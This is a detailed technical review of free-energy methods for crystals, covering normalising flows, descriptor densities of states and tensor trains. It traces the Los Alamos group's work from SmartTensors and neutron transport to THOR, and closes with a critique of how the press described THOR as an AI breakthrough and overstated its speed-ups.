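Other methods still use random samples but avoid the long chain of simulations in thermodynamic integration. They use a normalising flow, a neural network that turns one arrangement of atoms into another and can run in reverse. A Boltzmann generator uses a flow to generate arrangements with nearly the right Boltzmann weights, then corrects the weights.

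For a crystal, the starting point is usually the Einstein crystal, whose integral Z_E has a simple formula. The program draws random displacements x from its independent springs and applies the flow f. It then gives the new arrangement the weight

w = exp(−β[U(f(x)) − U_E(x)]) × |det J|

where U_E is the energy of the springs and det J measures how much the flow stretches the space around x. The integral is

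Z = Z_E ⟨w⟩

This is exact for any flow that can reach all the important arrangements. A good flow makes the weights nearly equal, so a small number of samples is enough.

To see why, suppose there is a single coordinate, with a reference spring of stiffness 9κ and a real spring of stiffness κ. The flow f(x) = 3x stretches the narrow reference distribution to the width of the real one, and every sample has weight 3, which is the correct ratio of the two integrals. Without the stretching, the average weight is still 3 in theory, but rare large displacements contribute so much that the variance of the weights is infinite.

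Taking more samples corrects for an imperfect flow, but the number needed can become enormous. Small errors for each atom multiply, so the effective sample size, the share of samples that are useful, falls steeply as the crystal grows.

The review *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025) describes earlier applications of flows to Lennard-Jones crystals, ice, and silicon with and without a missing atom. The early flows processed the positions of all the atoms at once, so they needed a lot of computation. For 512 particles of a simple model of ice, training took more than 330 GPU-days (a GPU is a processor suited to neural networks), and the effective sample size was only about 0.2%.

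In *Scalable Boltzmann Generators for equilibrium sampling of large-scale materials*, Schebek, Noé and Rogal (2025) made the flow depend only on each atom's surroundings. They trained it on 216 particles of the model ice in about four GPU-days, then applied it to larger crystals without further training. For up to 1,000 particles, the free energy was within 0.001 kT per particle (0.03 meV at 300 K) of the reference value. For 1,728 particles, the effective sample size was only 0.02%, equivalent to about ten useful samples out of 50,000.

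They also calculated a phase diagram for silicon, a test much like the one Truong and colleagues ran on tin. Under pressure, silicon changes from the diamond structure to the β-tin structure, the same two structures that tin has. Flows that take temperature and cell shape as inputs gave a phase boundary practically indistinguishable from the one found by conventional simulations. The calculation used 216 atoms and the Stillinger–Weber potential, which includes three-body forces. For the β-tin structure, applying the trained flow to much larger crystals gave less accurate free energies.

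In *Boltzmann Generators for Condensed Matter via Riemannian Flow Matching*, Hoffmann, Schebek and colleagues (2026) used a continuous flow, which moves the atoms gradually instead of in a fixed number of steps. They trained it directly on 1,000 particles of the model ice, with an effective sample size above 3%. For 512 particles, the free energy was accurate to about 10⁻⁴ kT per particle. However, the training needs samples from molecular dynamics, and the trained flow takes 10 to 100 times longer to use than a stepwise one. They leave more realistic potentials to future work.

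These methods are still slower than ordinary simulation when the potential takes little compute to evaluate. In *Assessing generative modeling approaches for free energy estimates in condensed matter*, Schebek, He and colleagues (2025) compared stepwise flows, continuous flows and FEAT, a related method that adds random motion to the path from the springs to the real crystal. They tested the methods on crystals of 64 to 256 particles.

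| | Training | Free energy from 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise flow | 3 days on four GPUs | Under 1 minute |
| Continuous flow | 1 day on one GPU | About 5 hours |
| FEAT | 1 day on one GPU | About 30 minutes |

The conventional calculation, which combines molecular dynamics simulations at a series of intermediate states, took only a few hours. All three new methods needed fewer energy evaluations than the conventional calculation on the model ice, but only FEAT did on Lennard-Jones crystals. The new methods could therefore save time when the potential takes long to evaluate, as a large neural network does, though these tests do not demonstrate that saving directly.

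### One calculation for many potentials

In *Agnostic calculation of atomic free energies with the descriptor density of states*, Swinburne, Lapointe and Marinica (2025) sample without first choosing a potential. Many machine-learned potentials turn each atom's surroundings into a list of numbers, called descriptors. In the simplest of these potentials, the energy per atom is w·D, where D is the average of these lists over the crystal's atoms and w holds the potential's adjustable parameters.

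Many arrangements of the atoms share the same D. If S(D) is the logarithm of their number, divided by the number of atoms, the free energy per atom of a large crystal is

F = minimum over D of [w·D − S(D)/β]

up to a known constant. The formula works because, in a large crystal, the arrangements around a single value of D contribute almost the whole integral. S does not depend on w. The researchers estimate it from simulations with a statistical technique called score matching, which fits the slope of S instead of S itself. After that, the free energy for a new set of parameters takes only microseconds.

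In tests on tungsten, molybdenum and iron, the free energies typically agreed with thermodynamic integration to within 1 to 2 meV per atom. This is less accurate than the flows were on model ice, but the potentials are realistic models of metals. Swinburne and colleagues also adjusted a non-magnetic model of iron so that the transition between two of its solid structures moved from 2030 K to 1063 K, without any new sampling. They discuss liquids only as a possible extension.

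### A faster calculation of something else

A tensor method also developed at Caltech has a larger speed-up than any of these, but it computes a different quantity. Phonons are the quantum counterparts of a crystal's normal modes, and anharmonic forces make them interact. Marco Bernardi, Yao Luo and colleagues compress the large tensors that describe interactions among three or four phonons. Caltech's *New AI Technique Unravels Quantum Atomic Vibrations in Materials* reports that this makes heat-transport calculations 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. Bernardi says that four-phonon calculations for complex materials now take 10 seconds instead of weeks.

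They use a sum of products instead of a tensor train, and a machine-learning program finds the best factors. The result describes phonon scattering and the crystal's thermal conductivity, but it does not give Z. The three-phonon tensors are closely related to the third derivatives in TT-SCHA's bubble correction, so similar compression might be useful there.

### Why the speed-ups cannot be ranked

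| Method | Liquids | Three dimensions | Potentials tested | Phase changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell network | Yes | Not yet | Hard disks | Forms a crystal, but converges slowly near freezing |
| Integral decimation | No | Not yet | Arrows in fixed places | No transition between liquid and solid |
| Tensor trains for correlations | Yes | Yes | Lennard-Jones | No boundary calculated |
| Normalising flows | A few hundred particles, in earlier work | Yes | Lennard-Jones, model ice, silicon | Between crystal structures |
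| Descriptor density of states | Not yet | Yes | Machine-learned models of metals | Between crystal structures |
| Phonon compression | No | Yes | Quantum-mechanical calculations | None calculated |

The tensor-network and neural-network studies have no test system in common, and each group measures its savings differently. The factor of 512 for tin is a ratio of core-hours, measured against Calphy. Park and colleagues count Monte Carlo steps in the Wang–Landau method, while Schebek, He and colleagues count energy evaluations. These ratios don't account for differences in accuracy. For a spring model with copper's structure, the rank-one formula needs very few energy evaluations but puts the free energy 0.25 kT per atom too high, whereas the best flows are accurate to 0.001 kT or better on their own test crystals.

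Schebek, He and colleagues have released their data for future comparisons, and their Lennard-Jones crystals would suit direct TT-cross. A rank-one calculation would need at most a few hundred energy evaluations. It would provide the missing test of an absolute free energy and show whether rank one is enough for a pair potential.

It would also be a hard test, because the data include two stackings of close-packed layers whose free energies differ by only 0.0053 kT per particle. If the rank-one error is again about 0.25 kT, the errors for the two structures must agree to within about 2% for the method to identify the more stable one reliably.

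## Where did THOR come from, and what else is it used for?

Los Alamos uses the name THOR for a general framework of tensor-network tools for high-dimensional integrals and partial differential equations. Direct TT-cross, the method used for crystals, is one application. Before turning to crystals, members of the same group used tensors to look for patterns in data and to simulate neutrons in plutonium.

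### SmartTensors: finding hidden causes in data

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2021) announced SmartTensors as software for finding hidden features in very large datasets. Boian Alexandrov, who later led the crystal project, was one of its principal investigators. According to the laboratory's *Tensor Team* page, Duc Truong, the first author of the crystal paper, was also instrumental in creating SmartTensors.

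The laboratory illustrates the problem with a noisy cocktail party. Several microphones record mixtures of voices, and the software has to work out how many people are speaking and what each of them sounds like. In its simplest form, this means splitting a table of measurements X into two smaller tables:

X(i, j) ≈ Σ W(i, s) H(s, j), with no negative entries in W or H

Here X(i, j) could be the sound energy at pitch i in microphone j. W describes the pitches in each voice s, and H describes how strongly each microphone picks up that voice. The sum has one term per speaker. Nobody knows the number of speakers in advance, so SmartTensors estimates it from the data.

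Excluding negative numbers helps make the answer meaningful. For any invertible matrix M, WH equals (WM)(M⁻¹H), so infinitely many sets of "voices" fit the same recordings. The constraint rules out most of these sets because they contain negative amounts of sound. The slides *SmartTensors JuliaCon2021* (2021) also say that the constraint makes the results interpretable.

A tensor train for an integral only has to give the right total, so its cores need not mean anything and can contain negative entries. One can also insert a matrix M and its inverse M⁻¹ between two cores without changing the result. The researchers know the function in advance and can calculate any entry, whereas a dataset contains only what somebody measured. In SmartTensors the rank is part of the answer, but for an integral it mainly determines the accuracy and the amount of computation.

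Researchers have applied SmartTensors to mutation patterns in cancer genomes, sources of groundwater contamination and anomalies in computer networks. The team also used it on a simulation of an asteroid hitting deep water, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *R&D 100 winner of the day*. SmartTensors won an R&D 100, an annual award for new technology, in 2021. The suite already included tensor trains. Los Alamos's *Software* page lists pyDNTNK, which fits non-negative tensor trains to large datasets.

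### The step to integrals

In 2023 Alexandrov, Manzini, Skau, Truong and Vuchkov published a paper in the journal *Mathematics* on numerical integration with low-rank tensor trains. Its title begins *Challenging the curse of dimensionality*. Truong and colleagues cite it in the crystal paper for their example of a 100-variable grid.

Dolgov and Savostyanov had already used tensor trains to compute integrals in more than a thousand dimensions by 2019, before the crystal paper. *Tensor-Train Numerical Integration of Multivariate Functions with Singularities* (2021) extends the approach to functions that become infinite at some points, and credits the basic idea to still earlier work. The crystal paper's contribution was to apply the approach to a crystal's Boltzmann factor, with pivots at the perfect lattice.

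### Neutrons in a block of plutonium

The group's main other application came the same year. In *Tensor Networks for Solving Realistic Time-independent Boltzmann Neutron Transport Equation*, Truong, Ortega and colleagues (2023) calculated whether a piece of plutonium can sustain a chain reaction. All six authors worked at Los Alamos, and three of them, Truong, Rasmussen and Alexandrov, also co-wrote the crystal paper.

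The unknown is the angular flux, which describes how many neutrons pass each point in each direction at each energy. The neutron transport equation is a balance:

neutrons moving away + neutrons removed by collisions = neutrons arriving by scattering + (1/k) × neutrons born in fission

The number k measures how far the material is from a steady chain reaction. At k = 1 the number of neutrons stays constant, above 1 it grows, and below 1 it falls toward zero.

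The first test was a published benchmark, a slab of plutonium-239 about 3.7 cm thick for which k is exactly 1. In an infinite block of the same material, the benchmark's data give a k of 3.24 × 0.0816 / (0.3264 − 0.2252), or about 2.6. The slab is only just critical because about 62% of its neutrons escape through the faces. Calculating that escape is the hard part because it depends on each neutron's position and direction.

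In three dimensions, the angular flux becomes a tensor with five indices: energy, direction, x, y and z. The largest calculation had 256 energy groups, 128 directions and 512 points along each axis, which makes 4.4 × 10¹² unknowns. The tensor for a crystal with 768 coordinates has far more indices, but each index of the flux tensor can take many more values.

The equation itself also has to go into tensor-train form. Cross interpolation is unnecessary because the researchers can write each term down directly. The term for movement along x, for example, acts on the five indices separately:

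- It leaves the energy unchanged.
- It multiplies by the x component of the direction.
- It averages neighbouring points along y and along z.
- It takes the difference between neighbouring points along x.

A product of five small matrices does all this, so the term has rank one. Neutrons enter through different faces depending on their direction, so the full equation needs a separate product for each of the eight combinations of left or right, up or down, and forwards or backwards.

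The researchers then split the indices into binary digits and give each digit its own core, an arrangement known as a quantized tensor train. An axis with 512 points becomes nine cores with two positions each, and the whole flux takes 42. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Guess a flux and a value of k.
2. Calculate how many neutrons scattering and fission would supply.
3. Find the flux that this supply would produce, adjusting the tensor train core by core.
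4. Update k from the change in fission, and repeat until k settles.

For step 3 they used a solver called AMEn, which adjusts the ranks as it runs. You can check the result by putting the flux back into the equation and measuring the mismatch. This check isn't available for cross interpolation of a Boltzmann factor, which has no such equation.

### What the benchmarks showed

On the slab, the tensor train's k was within about 10⁻⁷ of an ordinary solver's on the same grid, and the tensor train method was about ten times faster for the largest calculation.

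The three-dimensional test used a cube of the plutonium alloy used in Jezebel, an experiment from 1954–55. Because Jezebel itself was nearly spherical, the reference values came from PARTISN, the laboratory's standard transport code, rather than a measurement. PARTISN ran on a cluster with up to 1,152 cores, while the tensor-train calculation ran on a ten-core desktop.

| Points per axis | PARTISN, core-hours | Tensor train, core-hours | Ratio of core time | Ratio of elapsed time | Difference in k |
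|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 23 | 0.10 | 217 | 30 | 0.000065 |
| 256 | 214 | 0.16 | 1,349 | 94 | 0.000033 |
| 512 | 1,940 | 0.26 | 7,564 | 66 | 0.000034 |

The "more than 7500 times" in the paper's abstract is the ratio of core time on the finest grid, where the elapsed time fell from 101 minutes to 92 seconds. For a second quantity, the rate at which the number of neutrons grows, the ratio of core time was about 4,400.

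The tensor train's time rose only 2.5-fold as the number of unknowns rose 64-fold, so its advantage over PARTISN grows as the grid gets finer. But the finest grid was hardly necessary for computing k, because PARTISN's value changed by only 0.000025 between the coarsest and finest grids, less than the tensor train's error on the finest grid. The 23-core-hour PARTISN run therefore gives k at least as accurately as the largest tensor-train run, and the ratio of their core-hours is about 90.

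Using 256 energy groups also favours the tensor train. Los Alamos usually uses 30, because PARTISN's running time is proportional to the number of groups. With 32 groups, PARTISN would take about an eighth of the time, while the tensor train would lose only three of its 42 cores.

The paper also reports "yottabyte compression". Storing every entry of the matrix for movement and collisions would take about 130 yottabytes (a yottabyte is 10²⁴ bytes), while the compressed form takes less than half a megabyte. But almost all of the entries are zero, because each row involves at most eight neighbouring grid points at one energy and direction. The nonzero entries alone would take about 280 terabytes, and PARTISN avoids storing even those.

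The memory needed to store the solution is a fairer comparison. PARTISN needed 275 gigabytes to store the flux averaged over direction. The tensor train needed 1.15 megabytes to store the flux in every direction, which would take about 35 terabytes uncompressed at eight bytes a number. The compressed size hardly changed from one grid to the next.

It is unclear how much of the saving would remain in a real reactor. Both tests used a single uniform material with a simple shape. A reactor core contains fuel, coolant and control rods, and the flux can change abruptly where they meet, which may raise the ranks.

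### Neutrons that change with time

In November 2026 Alexandrov returned to neutrons with different co-authors. Adak, Vuchkov and colleagues (2026), in *A hybrid TT/QTT discontinuous Galerkin method with fixed-matrix upwinding*, followed bursts of neutrons through time and called the 2023 neutron paper the most similar earlier work. The authors list affiliations with the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, Sandia National Laboratories, the University of New Mexico and two companies, SLIC.AI and Tensor Medium. None lists Los Alamos. (Vuchkov was also an author of the 2023 integration paper.)

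Low-rank methods are harder to use on time-dependent problems because the ranks can grow as the flux evolves. Adak and colleagues proved that, for a uniform material, the ranks of the equation's terms have a limit that does not depend on the number of grid points, directions or energy groups, but they note that this does not limit the ranks of the solution.

They tested the compression on a made-up problem whose solution is a plain product, which by design is the easiest possible case to compress. Its final state took 13 kilobytes instead of 35 terabytes. The bursts are a better test because their position, direction and energy depend on one another.

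For these, the researchers used the time-stepping method TT-BUG. It updates the patterns from which the tensor train builds the flux, then solves a smaller problem using only those patterns. Their version adds new patterns when a neutron source switches on or when the existing ones no longer suffice. In selected runs, it was 15 to 20 times faster than AMEn, the solver from the 2023 paper, at similar errors.

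A burst calculation with about half a billion unknowns took 14.3 seconds on one processor. OpenSn, a conventional transport code, took 716 seconds on 24 processors, which is about 50 times the elapsed time and 1,200 times the processor time. Adak and colleagues warn that they did not match the two codes' errors and that the codes divide up space differently. They have also not proved that their version of TT-BUG converges.

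### Transport work by other groups

Photons obey a similar equation, and a team from the University of Michigan and Los Alamos that includes none of the crystal paper's authors has applied tensor trains to it. In *Thermal Radiation Transport with Tensor Trains*, Gorodetsky and colleagues (2025) treated all frequencies of radiation together and reached speed-ups of about 60 times and compression of about 1,000 times. In *Multigroup Thermal Radiation Transport with Tensor Trains*, Deshpande, Mullen and colleagues (2026) separated the frequencies into groups. They report compression above 100 times, but some tests ran only a little more than twice as fast.

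These factors are far below those for the plutonium cube, partly because Deshpande and colleagues use a different layout. They keep position and frequency together in one uncompressed core, since a material's absorption depends on both, and compress only the directions. The compression factor therefore can't exceed the number of directions divided by the rank, which is about 200 for 4,096 directions and a rank of 20. During each time step, the solver also needs an estimated 3 to 12 times more memory than you would calculate from these factors.

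*Incremental Tensor-Train Compression from Streaming TT-Formatted Data* (Shang, Guo and Peng, 2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Texas Tech University, presents an algorithm for reusing solutions that have already been computed. An engineer may need to solve a transport equation hundreds of times with slightly different materials. The algorithm takes each new solution in tensor-train form, subtracts what the earlier ones describe, and keeps the remainder only if it exceeds a set tolerance. The parts it keeps are then used to quickly approximate solutions for other materials.

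*A Fast, Accurate and Oscillation-free Spectral Collocation Solver for High-dimensional Transport Problems* (2025) presents a more general solver intended for uses such as reactor design and nuclear safeguards. Its tests include one on a grid so fine that a conventional solver would need millions of years on the most powerful computers.

### The grant, the software and the crystal method

The 2023 neutron paper and the crystal paper acknowledge the same grant, 20230067DR, from Laboratory Directed Research and Development, the programme through which Los Alamos funds its own research. SmartTensors came from an earlier project in the same programme.

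The shared funding and authors do not make the applications one algorithm:

| | SmartTensors | Neutron transport, 2023 | Crystals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Measured or simulated data | A known equation with an unknown solution | A known function |
| Indices | Depends on the data | 5, split into up to 42 binary digits | 768 for 256 atoms |
| How the factors are found | Fitting without negative numbers | Solving the equation core by core | Energies along chosen fibres |
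| Result | Hidden features | Neutron flux and k | One number, Z |

The low ranks for neutrons therefore reveal nothing about the ranks of a crystal's Boltzmann factor. Researchers have to test each new use separately.

The group also used different outside packages for different results. For the neutron calculations, it used Ivan Oseledets's *TT-Toolbox*, a MATLAB package with general routines for solving equations and cross interpolation. For the alloy work, Alexandrov and Petsev took one routine, which selects rows by the maximum-volume rule, from the Python package teneva.

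The name THOR does not appear in the crystal paper. Los Alamos used it in the September 2025 news release, which ends by stating that the THOR Project is available on GitHub. The release does not specify which calculations the code covers or what licence it is under.

Readers can partly reproduce the crystal results without that code. The rank-one formula needs only a few lines of code, and for copper Truong and colleagues give the densities and cite a published potential. Any grid that is fine and wide enough should give nearly the same energy and pressure. Tin also requires new simulations to prepare the two crystal structures at each pressure. The argon results are the hardest to reproduce from the paper alone, because they require the trained neural network and the distance between the two pivots, which the paper leaves out.

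## Is THOR artificial intelligence, and did the press describe it correctly?

THOR computes a crystal's configurational integral using numerical linear algebra, without a trained model. The only machine learning in the 2025 paper is the neural network that supplied the energies for argon. Los Alamos nevertheless calls the framework "THOR AI", and many news reports presented it as an AI breakthrough.

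### What the calculation contains

At rank one, the program turns the energies from one-atom scans into Boltzmann factors, adds them up with fixed weights and multiplies the sums. It adjusts no parameters and carries nothing over from one crystal to the next. The researchers choose the grid, the pivots and the rank themselves.

Truong and colleagues used a neural network to calculate energies only for argon. For copper and tin, they used conventional formulas. Researchers had also fitted those formulas to data, but few people would call tin's 14-parameter formula AI.

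The paper compares computing times only for tin, and its tin calculation used no neural network. Headlines that credit an AI with being 400 times faster take that figure from the tin calculation.

In the abstract of the journal version, Truong and colleagues use the words "machine learning" only for the argon potential and do not mention AI. In their 2026 paper, Alexandrov and Petsev also do not call either of their tensor-train methods AI. The only AI they mention is Claude, the language model they used to help prepare the paper.

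### The case for the label

Some specialists do describe cross interpolation as learning. Núñez Fernández, Ritter and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning tensor networks with tensor cross interpolation* that the algorithm "learns" a compact form of a whole tensor "from a tiny training data set". The tensornetwork.org page *Tensor Cross Interpolation (TT-cross)* also describes the algorithm as learning which slices of the tensor are important.

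The comparison has some basis, because standard cross interpolation resembles the active learning that produced the argon network. In both, the program uses what it has so far to decide which data to collect next, and the result predicts values that nobody has calculated.

But the 2025 crystal version doesn't search for pivots, because the researchers fix them in advance. It then uses a set rule to estimate missing values from known ones. Interpolating between two entries in a table of logarithms does the same, so calling this version's method learning would mean calling that interpolation learning too.

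TT-SCHA, the 2026 method for alloys, chooses its pivots adaptively, so the word "learning," as specialists use it, fits TT-SCHA better than it fits the method that Los Alamos announced as THOR AI.

The AI label probably has more to do with the group's earlier software, SmartTensors, which uses machine learning to find hidden features in data. On its *Tensor Team* page, Los Alamos National Laboratory calls that software the "SmartTensors AI Platform" and describes it as unsupervised machine learning, meaning that it looks for patterns without labelled examples. The page also lists several people who wrote the crystal paper, including Alexandrov, Truong and Nebgen.

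The laboratory then used the same description for work that involved no such data. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Tensor network approach achieves record yottabyte compression solving neutron transport equations* (2024) attributes the group's neutron calculations to "artificial intelligence methods". In those calculations, the researchers already knew the equation, and the program solved it numerically. The 2024 release calls Alexandrov the project's senior scientist, while the laboratory's 2025 release on THOR calls him a "senior AI scientist". The laboratory's website now lists the THOR release under the topic "Super Intelligence".

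The term "AI" has no agreed definition, and a laboratory can name its software as it likes. But most readers will take "AI" to mean a system that has learned from data, which is not true of the integration method in the crystal paper.

### From preprint to headlines

Truong and colleagues posted their preprint in May 2025. *Physical Review Materials* published the paper on 27 August, according to the reference in SciTechDaily's *AI Breakthrough Finally Cracks Century-Old Physics Problem* (2025). Los Alamos issued its press release on 15 September, and the University of New Mexico published nearly the same text the next day, with added remarks by Petsev.

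The first reports came within days. The Turkish website Bizsiziz reposted an article titled *US lab solves 100-year-old physics puzzle by cracking curse of dimensionality*, which it credits to the technology site Interesting Engineering and which dates the announcement to "Monday". The trade publication AIwire ran the story on 17 September. The popular-science site SciTechDaily published its version on 12 October under the byline of the University of New Mexico, and the Iranian news agency ANA carried the same story in English on 17 October.

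A second round of press coverage began in March 2026. ScienceDaily's *THOR AI solves a 100-year-old physics problem in seconds* (2026) appeared on 15 March, and a blog's automatic feed copied the summary the same day. Machine Herald's *Los Alamos THOR Framework Uses Tensor Networks* (2026) followed on 19 March, and Intelligibberish's *THOR AI Solves 100-Year-Old Physics Problem 400x Faster* (2026) on 26 March. On 20 April, the French AI school aivancity published an article in French, which also has an English version.

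ScienceDaily's summary called THOR a "new AI framework" 200 days after the journal published the paper, and aivancity called the paper "recent" a month later. The crystal method had not changed in the meantime, but a reader who saw the story in the spring of 2026 could easily have taken it for a new result.

The articles by SciTechDaily and Interesting Engineering quote only the researchers, as does Inside Telecom's undated retelling, *AI Cracks Code that Stumped Physicists for 100 Years*. The closest thing to a comment from an independent physicist is under the SciTechDaily article, where a reader points out that the method is specific to configurational integrals and "Not a general purpose tool".

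### "A century-old problem"

The press releases share the title *AI tensor network-based computational framework cracks a 100-year-old physics challenge*. The age of 100 years is about right if one counts from 1902, when Gibbs introduced the partition function.

The word "cracks" is harder to defend, because the integral has a different value for every material, temperature and volume, so nobody can solve it once and for all. Physicists could already calculate the free energies of many crystals by other means. Petsev is more careful in the University of New Mexico's release, where he says that solving the integral "directly" has been considered impossible. That is true if "directly" means summing over a full grid.

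Truong is less careful in the Los Alamos release, where he says the work replaces "century-old simulations and approximations". Some of the approximations are that old, but the simulations date only from the 1950s.

The press also made the project's origin sound more dramatic. According to the University of New Mexico's release, Alexandrov described his team's methods to Petsev, who thought of the configurational integral "as a test problem". In SciTechDaily's version, Petsev realised that the methods could be applied to a task "previously regarded as impossible". Inside Telecom shortened this to say that the methods "could do what once seemed impossible". Neither outlet mentions that the integral was meant to test tools the group already had.

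### "Seconds" instead of "thousands of hours"

The word "seconds" comes from the paper's abstract, unlike the phrase about a century. The press releases added the comparison with "thousands of hours", but that compares the time for one integral with the time for a whole phase diagram.

Press reports also left out the word "core" when they wrote that the conventional calculation for tin took "thousands of hours". It took 2,560 core-hours. Intelligibberish changed the phrase to "thousands of supercomputer hours", which is far more computing. The work would take a little over two hours if it were divided evenly among the 1,152 cores that the group used for its largest conventional neutron calculations.

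The "weeks of supercomputer time" in many articles come from Los Alamos, which wrote that calculations of this kind often take that long. It did not say that any calculation in the paper did. ScienceDaily's summary puts this figure next to the claim that THOR is hundreds of times faster, so the two look like parts of the same comparison.

The Interesting Engineering article says THOR cuts the calculation from weeks to "seconds", but a few paragraphs later it calls the calculation "solvable in hours". For the tin diagram, "hours" is correct if it means core-hours, since the article gives THOR's time as 5.8 core-hours.

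### "400 times faster"

The figure of 5.8 helps to explain the best-known number in the coverage, "more than 400". Dividing 2,560 by 5.8 gives 441, which fits better than the 512 obtained from 5 core-hours. So the 5 may be rounded down from the time the laboratory used, although the article does not give a source for its figure.

The number soon lost its connection to tin:

| | Speed-up | Compared with |
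|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos release | "more than 400 times" | "the best Los Alamos simulations" |
| AIwire | "400x" | Not stated in the headline |
| Bizsiziz | "up to 400 times" | Molecular dynamics |
| Inside Telecom | "almost 400 times", later "more than 400 times" | "traditional supercomputers", later Los Alamos's models |
| Machine Herald | "400 times" | Molecular dynamics |
| ScienceDaily | "hundreds of times" | "slow simulations" |

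"More than 400 times", "almost 400 times" and "up to 400 times" can't all be right. "Up to 400 times" turns the laboratory's minimum into a maximum. The comparison with supercomputers also makes little sense, because THOR is a method of calculation and could run on a supercomputer.

None of these versions names thermodynamic integration, the chain of simulations that took the 2,560 core-hours.

### "Without loss of accuracy"

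This phrase also came from the laboratory. In their abstract, Truong and colleagues make the narrower claim that the method "accurately reproduces" simulation results for three crystals. The rank-one version later gave pressures for the alloy NiAl that were off by 6 to 16%.

The statement that THOR matches "the best Los Alamos simulations" also overstates how demanding the reference calculations were. The simulations of copper and argon were small and short, and for tin the team ran Calphy, a package that anyone can use.

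Later versions of the story made stronger claims. Inside Telecom described the results as "identical" to those of the laboratory's most sophisticated models. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, concluded that AI can produce "exact theories, not just approximations". Truong and colleagues applied a numerical approximation to an existing theory, which Gibbs had published more than a century earlier.

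### Errors that came from the AI label

Some of the worst mistakes come from taking the name literally. According to Inside Telecom, THOR can "uncover physical laws that humans never derived", and its success raises the question of whether scientists still need to understand their results. The article also describes molecular dynamics and Monte Carlo as machine-learning techniques, although neither needs training data.

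Anyone can see how THOR gets its answers by following the rank-one formula from start to finish. But the Los Alamos release probably encouraged people to think of THOR as a machine that makes discoveries, because it credits the method with identifying crystal symmetries that the researchers supply. Inside Telecom wrote that the technique lets "the AI" identify them. In its English version, aivancity lists learning physical structures among THOR's features, although direct TT-cross starts from a crystal structure that the researchers already know.

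Other errors are simple copying mistakes. Intelligibberish attributes Petsev's remark about the age of the universe to Alexandrov. ANA's *AI Breakthrough Finally Cracks Century-Old Physics Problem* (2025) credits *Physical Review Materials* with the statement that an AI framework had solved the problem, but the statement comes from SciTechDaily's rewrite of the press release.

Machine Herald published an article credited to Claude Opus 4.6, a language model. Its headline doesn't mention "AI" and correctly describes THOR as a framework that uses tensor networks.
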